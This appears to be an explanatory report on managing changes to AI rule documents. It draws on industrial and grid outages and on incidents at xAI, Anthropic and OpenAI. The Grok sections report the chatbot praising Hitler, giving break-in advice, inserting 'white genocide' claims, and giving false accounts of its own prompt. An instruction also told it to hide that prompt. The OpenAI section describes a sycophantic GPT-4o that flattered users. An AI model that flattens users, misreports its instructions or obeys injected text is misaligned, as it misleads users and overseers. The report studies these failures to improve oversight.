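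Six months of operation provided a more realistic test. For roughly the first 35 closures of the entrance valve, the relief valve was also set at 700 psi, so its failure to open first was not obviously a fault. In May 1999 the mechanic lowered the setting to 650 psi on instructions from "someone" in engineering. The relief valve should then have opened first, yet the entrance valve closed six more times. Olympic did not investigate, because it believed the entrance valve was working as designed.

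A team that edits a refund rule would make the mechanic's mistake if it asked the agent to state the new rule and took a correct answer as proof that the agent follows it. The team needs to check whether the agent refuses the refund when a customer argues and the payment tool is available. The comparison is weaker for preventing the fault, because the manufacturer knew exactly which parts had to change along with the setting, but nobody can list exactly which sentences in a prompt must change along with an edited rule.

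### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the software installed on each customer's machine, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 an update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the disruption reached airlines, banks and healthcare. This was an IT failure, and it could affect operational technology only where the equipment or its operators depended on Windows computers with Falcon installed.

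CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company updates its sensor in two ways. New versions of the program go through lengthy testing, including a Microsoft certification scheme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out content files of patterns for the sensor to look for, which lets the company respond quickly to new kinds of attack. It correctly describes this content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but code in the kernel acts on the file, so a bad file can make that code fail.

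In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to its sensor to detect attacks that misuse certain channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. When the sensor tried to read that field, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

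Several safeguards could have caught the mismatch.

| Safeguard | Why the fault got through | CrowdStrike's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 in the code. | The tools now check that the numbers match. |
| Tests of the new feature | All the test patterns had a wildcard in field 21. | Tests try a specific value in every field. |
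| The Content Validator, a program that checks content files | It relied on the definition and assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. | It will check patterns against the number of values the sensor really supplies. |
| Trial in a working sensor | CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature with one test pattern and did not repeat this for each new pattern. | It tests every new pattern. |
| The sensor's own code | It did not check that a field existed before reading it. | It now checks. |
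| Release | The new patterns did not go out in stages. | A small group receives each pattern first, and CrowdStrike gathers data before widening the release. |

The validator's error is the easiest one to repeat with documents. It compared the new file with a written description of the sensor that wrongly listed 21 fields. The file also had 21 fields, so it passed. Running the file in a sensor would have exposed the problem.

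The validator was also the only check CrowdStrike describes for these patterns before their release. Each affected machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on one of those channels, so releasing the file to a small group first would probably have revealed the fault quickly. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. The company corrected the file, and by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

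CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when and where they receive content updates. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its process from development to release. CrowdStrike wrote the published analysis itself, and the analysis explains the software fault in much more detail than the earlier decision to release content without staging.

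Rule documents also need at least one test that depends on the part that changed. Suppose a team extends a refund window from 24 to 48 hours, and none of its test customers cancels between those times. The results will be the same before and after the edit, even if the agent ignores the new limit. The comparison with CrowdStrike is weak because its file crashed affected sensors in the same way, so one good test case or a small first release would have been enough to reveal the fault. An agent may misapply a rule in only one conversation out of 500, and a staged release that starts with 100 conversations would then have about an 82% chance of showing nothing wrong.

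## Control-centre outages on the North American power grid

Accidents such as the one at Bellingham show how a routine change can do harm, but not how often poorly managed changes cause failures. Counts are available for the control centres of the North American power grid, whose operators report computer outages to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). One of NERC's standards for the grid, CIP-010, requires utilities to check their most important computers regularly for unauthorised changes.

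### What an energy management system does

An energy management system is the set of computers that people in a control centre use to watch and control the grid. Its core is the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which collects measurements from substations and power stations and sends back commands, for example to open a circuit breaker.

Other programs depend on those measurements. The state estimator combines them with a model of the network to calculate voltages, including at places without a sensor. Contingency analysis uses that result to predict what would happen if, say, a transmission line failed. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply and demand balanced.

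If SCADA fails, operators can no longer see the state of the grid or switch equipment remotely, and the other programs lose their data. But electricity keeps flowing, and operators can telephone power stations with instructions, send staff to substations, and ask neighbouring control centres to watch their area.

### How NERC collects and codes the reports

Utilities must report a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 minutes or more. They can also voluntarily report partial failures, such as losing only the state estimator. Analysts establish what happened and then assign cause codes. A root cause is the factor without which the event would not have happened. An event can also have several contributing causes, so the same event may be counted under more than one of them.

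Many of the codes end in "less than adequate". According to a footnote in NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), the phrase means only that the arrangement was not sufficient to prevent the event, and does not imply negligence. A careful review that missed a fault can therefore get the same code as no review at all.

### The 74 complete outages of 2012 to 2014

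NERC's *Preventable SCADA/EMS Events*, an advisory to utilities, covers 74 complete outages between 10 April 2012 and 27 January 2014. Software failure contributed to 33 of them, inadequate testing to 29, and inadequate change management to over half. An earlier advisory had found the same three themes in 20 outages. NERC calls software failure "an occurrence rather than a true cause", because someone still has to find out why the software failed. The software usually failed because of a bug or a mistake in configuring, installing or maintaining it.

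NERC divides change management into five areas of weakness. The advisory's examples illustrate them:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Inadequate review of the risks | The designers did not consider what would happen if the alarm function stopped working, and the whole system failed. |
| Ignoring effects on other systems | Staff ran several study programs on the live servers without checking that enough memory would remain for the real-time programs. |
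| Inadequate support from the vendor | A vendor sent out a file as a fix without testing it, and gave inaccurate instructions. |
| Making a change too late | Utilities knew that their ageing systems needed changes but put them off. |
| Insufficient checks that the change worked | Staff changed the settings of network devices and tested them only at the primary site. |

In most of the outages that NERC traced to poor testing after a modification, staff had tested the change at the primary control centre but not at the backup. In one case, they had rerouted the circuits to substations and checked the connections only from the primary site. Faults like these stayed hidden until the primary failed and the backup had to take over. Some utilities had also tested the switch to the backup only on paper.

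A customer-service agent can have the same problem if its operator keeps a backup model for when the main one is unavailable. If a team edits the refund policy and tests it only on the main model, the team doesn't know how the backup will apply the new text, or even whether the backup loads it.

NERC advises against upgrading both sites at once, so that a bad upgrade can't disable both. A team can still test both sites by upgrading one, running it for a while, and then upgrading the other. At Bellingham, by contrast, the system had already copied the suspect records to the standby computer.

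Delay can also do harm. Some of these outages happened because a known fix had not been installed. The equivalent in a rule document would be an instruction that everyone knows is wrong but that stays in use while a correction waits for approval.

### What later counts show

NERC's analysis of 2018 to 2020 covers 220 events and includes partial failures, so its total cannot be compared with the earlier 74. When NERC published the figures, analysts had processed 203 of these events and found no root cause for 68, often because the fault lay in a vendor's product or because the utility knew what had failed but not why.

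The most common root cause was management and organisation, with 67 events. That is a third of the processed events, or half of the 135 with a known root cause. Design and engineering came second, with 27% of the 135.

The 67 cannot all be counted as failures of change management, because the category also includes supervision, resource allocation, work planning, and failure to act on an earlier event. NERC does not publish a separate figure for change management. One of its examples does concern a change. A network team working from home updated a utility's network equipment over a remote connection. The work cut both the control centre's link to SCADA and the team's own connection, so the team did not notice the problem. NERC thinks that someone from the control room should have been on the call, because they would have seen it at once.

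Analysts also recorded more specific contributing causes: inadequate communications paths (69 times), software failure (56), poor data quality (39), faulty configuration during maintenance or modification (38), and errors that staff had no means of detecting (36). Changes can cause several of these problems. For example, a wrong network setting can count as a communications problem.

A newer analysis, covering 2019 to 2023, is among the papers in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024). It assigns each of 263 events to one of four groups:

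| Failure | Software | Communications | Maintenance | Facility, such as lost power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete loss of monitoring or control | 31 | 49 | 39 | 21 | 140 |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 49 | 10 | 27 | 3 | 89 |
| Other partial failures | 3 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 34 |
| All events | 83 | 75 | 73 | 32 | 263 |

The "maintenance" group, which includes change management, upgrades, planning of work and testing, accounts for 28% of events. The share caused by changes may differ, because NERC counts some failures that followed a change, such as a firewall change, under communications.

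### What the counts leave out

Like HSE's analysis of control-system incidents, NERC's counts leave out the changes that went well, so they can't show how risky a typical change is or how much it helps to manage changes well. If utilities also managed half of their harmless changes poorly, finding poor management in half of the outages would be no evidence that it causes them.

Trends are uncertain too, because reporting is partly voluntary. Reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020. But in April 2019 a revised standard clarified that utilities in the United States and several Canadian provinces had to report only complete losses, and NERC thinks many then stopped reporting partial ones. NERC also attributes part of the fall to utilities putting support staff on site around the clock, because the staff fixed many faults within 30 minutes.

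The outages also did little visible damage. From 2018 to 2020 none of them led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load, and NERC reports the same for 2019 to 2023, when the average event lasted about 73 minutes. An outage becomes dangerous if it coincides with a disturbance on the grid, when operators most need to see what is happening. Operators manage during outages because they have practised working without the system and have neighbours who can see part of their network. A company whose agent handles refunds could prepare similarly by keeping staff who can process refunds by hand while it withdraws a bad rule.

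### Lessons published since 2020

NERC also publishes short accounts of individual events, without naming the utilities. These accounts show more clearly than the counts how a tested change can still fail.

Both losses of automatic generation control in the 2018 to 2020 data came from bugs in regular updates to that software. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a subtler failure, in a lesson published in September 2022. Certain new malware signatures (patterns that an antivirus program looks for) activated a hidden flaw in the antivirus program on a utility's servers. The servers froze and the operators lost the use of the system. The utility's test servers had not shown the problem because they read and wrote far fewer files than the live ones. Nearly two years later, CrowdStrike's update exposed an old fault in much the same way.

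An agent's test environment can also be less demanding than real use. A rule that works in a short test conversation may fail in a long one, where the agent must also attend to many pages of other text.

In two other cases, the system kept running but gave bad results. After a quarterly network model update in 2023, an error in translating the model caused automatic generation control to send invalid instructions to power stations. In a case published in 2022, the state estimator continued to produce solutions after a model update even though some of its measurements had stopped changing. These failures resemble those of an agent with a bad rule more closely than a crash does.

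In *NERC Lessons Learned*, Dajewski (2025) of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes an outage that began after a utility replaced a failed satellite (GPS) clock. The utility's servers took the time from such clocks, and the new one was 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years, behind. After the replacement, workstations showed different times and the logs developed problems. The next day staff forced the servers to use the new clock, and the control centre lost monitoring and control. Staff restored the system by disconnecting the clock and reconfiguring the servers.

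GPS signals have traditionally numbered the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then started again, so the clock had probably placed the date in the wrong cycle. Such an error is easy to miss because the day of the week and the time of day are still correct. One of the lessons was to verify both the date and the time whenever a time source changes. The new clock would have looked like a replacement in kind, and the discrepancies on the third day gave staff a chance to find out that it wasn't.

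Several lessons concern failover, the automatic change to backup equipment. In 2023 a failover between two firewalls stopped halfway, and the utility lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it moved to its backup control centre. NERC now recommends a health check that confirms the firewall can reach devices beyond the network switch it plugs into.

PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) covers another loss of monitoring, which followed a communication failure between two control centres. Its recommendations include adding enough redundant machines to avoid a "split brain", in which two sites each act as if they were in charge. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson on a SCADA failover.

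### How CIP-010 detects unauthorised changes

CIP-010 is a mandatory cybersecurity standard for utilities. The version in force, CIP-010-4, requires a utility to record a baseline for each computer or group of computers, listing the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline, and then has 30 days to update it.

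At least once every 35 days, the utility compares its high-impact systems, such as those in the largest control centres, with their baselines. It must document and investigate any unauthorised change it finds. Otherwise, staff could easily resolve a mismatch by updating the baseline, which would make an intruder's program or a colleague's shortcut part of the approved state. The standard also requires baselines and authorised changes for medium-impact systems, but not the 35-day comparison.

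In March 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, approved a new version of CIP-010 along with ten other revised standards. They take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revisions are meant to let utilities securely use virtualisation, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) counts CIP-010 among the standards with the most significant operational changes.

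The new version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, no longer requires the list. Simulated computers can appear and disappear within minutes, so a list for each one would be hard to keep current. Instead, the utility must authorise changes that alter how its cybersecurity controls behave, then verify that those controls still work. For high-impact systems, it must also test such changes first, and record how the test environment differs from the live one and what it did to allow for the differences. Under a rule like this, someone in the antivirus case would have had to ask whether the lighter load on the test servers mattered.

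The 35-day interval and the duty to investigate remain. The checks will have to cover seven kinds of change, including changes to software, login methods and security logging. A utility can claim an exception where its equipment can't do this monitoring. FERC (2026) addresses the need for oversight and alternative safeguards in those cases.

CIP-010-5 has its own version of replacement in kind. A new high-impact system normally needs an active vulnerability assessment before it goes into use, but a "like replacement" does not if its configuration has already been assessed. This is stricter than requiring a part to meet its specification, because someone must already have examined the same configuration. The same condition would work for restoring an approved version of a rule document.

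### Applying baseline comparison to rule documents

Comparing a rule document with its baseline is much easier than comparing a control system with its baseline. A program can compare short fingerprints of the approved text and the stored file in well under a second, so the check can run every time the agent starts. There is no reason to wait 35 days, during which an agent could apply an unapproved rule to thousands of customers.

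This would catch approval drift. It would catch loading drift only if the program also examined the text that the harness sends to the model. It would miss factual and behavioural drift, because the text stays the same in both. It would also miss an approved edit that was a mistake, and staff had intended most of the changes in NERC's examples.

The new version's focus on behaviour helps with some of this, but it depends on the utility knowing in advance which changes affect a control. An engineer can usually tell that a new firewall setting will affect one, but someone rewording a rule often can't tell whether the new wording will change what the agent does. A team managing rule documents would therefore do better to combine the two versions of the standard. It would record the full text and authorise every departure from it, as CIP-010-4 requires for software, and then test the agent's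 behaviour, as CIP-010-5 requires for security controls. It should also repeat those tests on a schedule to catch behavioural drift.

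## Changes to the Grok chatbot's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately or tag @grok in a post on the social network X to get a reply. Because these replies are public, outsiders could see three failures in 2025 for themselves, but they mostly had to rely on xAI to explain the causes. Comparing the prompt file with its approved version would probably have missed the worst failure because, by xAI's account, separate code added the harmful instructions to the prompt.

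### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation. The model's displayed reasoning referred to an instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* reports that TechCrunch reproduced this once. The user Wyatt Walls posted the instruction's wording, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and, according to MacRumors (2025), traced it to the part of the prompt that returns search results.

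Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. He added that Musk had not been involved. The instruction's existence is therefore well established, but the account of who added it and why comes only from xAI.

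Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system working, because users could see the prompt. But xAI did not yet publish its prompts, and The Decoder (2025) points out that this one contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin described that instruction as a precaution against showing the prompt by accident. Customers caught the bad rule only after it was already in use.

### May: a change that bypassed review

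On 14 May the reply bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that a New York Times reporter documented the pattern first and that Gizmodo and CNBC independently confirmed it.

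xAI explained itself late the next day. It said that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time to direct a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's existing code review for prompt changes. VentureBeat, which reprinted the statement, noted that xAI gave no names and did not explain exactly what had changed or how it got past the review.

Grok's own answers could not establish what its instructions were, because a model can produce a plausible but false description of its prompt. In some replies, Grok said it had been instructed to treat the genocide claims as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote them, it answered no.

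According to xAI, the employee who changed the instructions in February had not asked anyone first. By May there was a review process, but someone bypassed it. A review that employees can skip works only if everyone chooses to follow it. A stronger safeguard is software that rejects any prompt without a second person's recorded approval.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, along with a changelog, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

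### July: retired instructions return

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that Grok also gave X users advice on breaking into a named man's house. xAI disabled the bot on the afternoon of 8 July.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the bot and passes its results to it. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted, and they remained active for 16 hours.

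xAI looked for the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. With a prompt, a team can collect posts that drew bad replies and run them with all the instructions in place, to confirm that the fault recurs. It then deletes one line, runs the same posts several times, counts the bad replies, restores the line and moves on to the next. If the bad replies stop whenever a particular line is missing, that line is part of the cause. xAI did not publish its counts or say which combinations it tried.

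Deleting instructions one at a time can mislead about which ones cause a fault. If either of two instructions is enough to cause it, deleting only one changes nothing. If the fault needs both, deleting either one fixes it, even though neither does harm alone. Testing combinations avoids this problem but takes more work. The retired set had 11 instructions, which makes 11 single deletions, 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations in total.

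xAI blamed three of the lines. They told the bot to:

- speak bluntly, even if this offended "people who are politically correct";
- pick up on a post's language, context and tone, and reply in kind;
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat information already in the post.

None of these lines is an instruction to express hatred, and in a friendly thread about football the bot would probably give a friendly reply. But in a thread of antisemitic posts, matching the tone means sounding antisemitic. The instruction to be engaging without repeating anything encourages the bot to go further than the last post, and the line about causing offence removes a reason to hold back. xAI said that the lines led the bot to ignore its core values in certain circumstances and to reinforce users' leanings, including hate speech in the same thread.

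The retired instructions also required the bot to seek the truth and stay neutral. That was a general principle, while the instruction about tone applied directly to every reply, and no rule set the priority between them. A reviewer reading the lines one by one could easily approve them all, because the conflict appears only when someone tests them together on a hostile thread.

xAI said that it deleted the retired instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Those threads belong in the bot's regression set, so that every later change has to pass them too.

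### Which July change did what

xAI had also edited the prompt openly. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a report from The Verge, dates the edit to 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, about 31 hours before the upstream update. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another said that its answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. GitHub logs show that xAI removed the second line on the night of 8 July, according to Saeedy.

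This edit looked like the cause until xAI disclosed the upstream update. Before then, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to the edit, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

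The timing fits xAI's explanation better, since the worst posts came after the upstream update, when the public edit had already been in place for more than a day. xAI also soon restored a similar permission, so it evidently did not regard the original one as the main cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised prompt as allowing politically incorrect claims backed by "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

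Neither change explains everything, because Grok had repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood before the new lines appeared on GitHub. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and The Verge noted that xAI might have made other changes that were not public. xAI removed both the public line and the retired instructions, so the end of the outburst doesn't show which of them mattered. The company also had an interest in blaming an accident in its code rather than a line it had added on purpose.

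A fairly simple experiment would separate the effects of the two changes. xAI could run Grok on the same hostile threads with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. If the bad replies were common only with both, the public edit would have contributed to them, even though it looked harmless for a day. xAI has not published such a comparison.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters tested the public edits. They loaded old published prompts into Grok and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it used the 16 May prompt, but named the left when it used the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions.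 This is good evidence that the published edits changed Grok's political answers. It doesn't show that they led to praise for Hitler, and the reporters could not test instructions that xAI had never published.

### How the May remedies fared in July

| Remedy | Public edit of 6 July | Upstream update of 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Outsiders could read the new lines, but only once they were public. | The published file did not reveal the added text. |
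| Checks on employees' edits | Review might have caught a problem if it included realistic tests. Musk had announced an update, so the edit was probably authorised. | Review could have caught it only if it covered code that adds text to the prompt, as well as the prompt itself. |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Monitors could have flagged bad replies after release. | Monitors could have shortened the outburst but not prevented it. |

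The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and reports, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that it was not there. Another line from the retired set, about being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to mainstream media, matches text that Saeedy quotes from the 16 May file. The public had therefore seen part of the retired set that came back, but not the line about offending people.

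The update went live late at night, so monitoring should have helped most in the first hours. xAI said that its staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. There may have been few bad replies overnight, or the monitors may have missed them. The bot kept running until mid-afternoon, and that delay is harder to excuse. A team can shorten such a delay by deciding in advance which kinds of reply justify switching the bot off, and who may do it without asking permission.

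xAI also said that it tests the whole bot, including with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, before connecting a new model to it. It did not say whether the upstream update went through those tests. If it didn't, xAI had overlooked that changing this code could change the bot's rules. If it did, the tests probably lacked the right kind of thread.

The most direct check would have been to save the full text that reached the model before and after the update and compare the two. The comparison would have shown the retired instructions as added text before anyone had to judge whether they were dangerous. This tests for loading drift, and it works even when the author of a code change does not know that the change affects the prompt.

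On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced another safeguard, a filter to block hate speech before the bot posts it. Such a filter can stop harmful replies whatever caused them, but only if it recognises them as harmful. It might have stopped the praise for Hitler, but it would have had more trouble with the replies in May, which VentureBeat called coherent and sometimes nuanced. Those replies were wrong mainly because nobody had asked about South Africa.

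### Why a published prompt may differ from the one in use

xAI publishes templates, which software turns into a finished prompt at run time. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces one from May 2025. It includes a line about searching the web unless a setting has disabled search, and a passage about remembering past conversations only if memory is on. Two users can therefore get different instructions from the same file. The template alone doesn't show which settings were active for a particular reply.

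Other software can also add text to the prompt, as the upstream code did in July. According to Willison, xAI updated the repository by hand, so the company could start using a new prompt before publishing it. He recommended that xAI automatically publish each prompt when deploying it. This would remove the delay but would still miss text that other software added later, unless xAI published the fully assembled prompt.

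Even an exact copy of the prompt would not fully explain the bot's behaviour. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. Changes in search results could also have caused this.

### The repository and later incidents

For a while, xAI used the repository to explain its fixes. In mid-July 2025, it found that when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, the model looked for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

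In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as releasing its prompts regularly. By late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* rated the repository "Inactive" and showed that it had last changed six months earlier. xAI more likely stopped publishing revisions than stopped making them, since it had revised the prompts several times in July 2025 alone. When xAI announced the policy, DiResta had warned that it could prove to be "transparency theater".

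Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, recalls a period when Grok praised Musk as smarter than Einstein. Masnick and Bode, in *grok*, describe lawsuits over non-consensual images that Grok generated around the start of 2026. In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes these to prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as instructions. A week later, users received nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. An up-to-date changelog would have let outsiders check whether xAI had edited the published prompts shortly before either of the August incidents.

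## How Anthropic and OpenAI change prompts and behaviour documents

In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a harmful change after running their usual tests. In April 2026, Anthropic traced part of a decline in Claude Code's quality to two sentences in the system prompt. A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Both companies then explained what they had tested and what they had missed.

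### Two sentences about length

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes:

| Change | In use | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so that the model thought for less time before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
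| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the third was an edit to a rule document. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps it with hard problems but makes it more expensive to run. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt with two length limits: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

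Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line together with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Engineers still investigating the complaints then removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. In one test, this line made both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 perform 3% worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't explain why a word limit would harm coding. The agent may work out its next step partly in the text it writes between tool calls. The limit on that text had no exception for difficult tasks, while the limit on final responses did. A reviewer could have questioned this difference before any test. Anthropic doesn't say which limit caused the harm, but it says the limits hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

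### How much of the decline came from the prompt

The prompt edit can't have caused any complaint made before 16 April. From then until 20 April, it was the only one of the three problems still affecting people with an up-to-date version of Claude Code. Those who switched to Opus 4.7 had little chance of noticing its effect, because they had never used that model in Claude Code without the line.

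Anthropic gives too little data to rank the three causes by the harm they did. It says that its tests found "slightly lower intelligence" at the reduced reasoning effort, but gives no figure. It also doesn't measure the effect of the bug, which caused the forgetfulness and repetition that users described. The 3% drop comes from a single test, and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that test contains or whether the figure is in percentage points. In a broad set of tests, one score may fall by chance, but this is less likely when two models show the same drop.

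A loss of this size is hard to detect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its test tasks before an edit and 77% afterwards. A team that tried each task once would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but a few dozen tasks would still be far too few.

Anthropic also found this fault partly by luck. It was examining the prompt line by line because of complaints that mostly had other causes, and without those complaints the line might have stayed much longer.

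Reasoning effort can also change by accident. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and unintentionally shortened a third, which it restored on 4 February. The result of testing a rule at one level of effort may not hold at another, so the baseline for a rule document should include the effort setting.

### The controls Anthropic promised

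Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue to measure the effect of individual lines. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic would also test it more widely, leave it in limited use for a while, and release it gradually. More of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code instead of the one for testing new features.

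Testing every change is the right starting point. The extra precautions are less certain to be used, because someone first has to recognise that a change might reduce capability. In this case Anthropic had reason to suspect this, because it knew that writing more helped the model with hard problems.

Another new control restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Anthropic wrote the length limits for Opus 4.7, but they also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. However, the control is only guidance in Anthropic's own CLAUDE.md file, and Anthropic warns customers that such files are not enforced. Software that blocks a line from loading for the wrong model would be more dependable.

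A shorter prompt would be easier to test line by line. According to Willison, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% by mid-2026. Willison also notes that long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' work worse. Deletions are edits too, though, and removing a line that is still needed can do harm.

### OpenAI's decision to release a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

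This was mainly a change to the model, so reviewers had no new sentence to question. OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

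Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved in ordinary conversation:

- Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the small group that tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

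OpenAI released an update that had done well on every measure, despite a few people's misgivings, because users had liked it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often like answers that agree with them, so flattery can raise a model's score. Including more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The expert testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on whether the answers pleased them.

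OpenAI already had a written rule against this fault. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, has "an entire section" against sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

Until then, the tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems could all block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add a test for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

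These are better grounds for a decision, but OpenAI doesn't say how serious an objection has to be or who decides. The same managers could again release a popular model despite testers' vague unease. A firmer rule would be to hold the release until someone has turned the testers' complaint into a test and run it.

### How OpenAI withdrew the update

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone has to review a stopgap edit like this once the old model is back.

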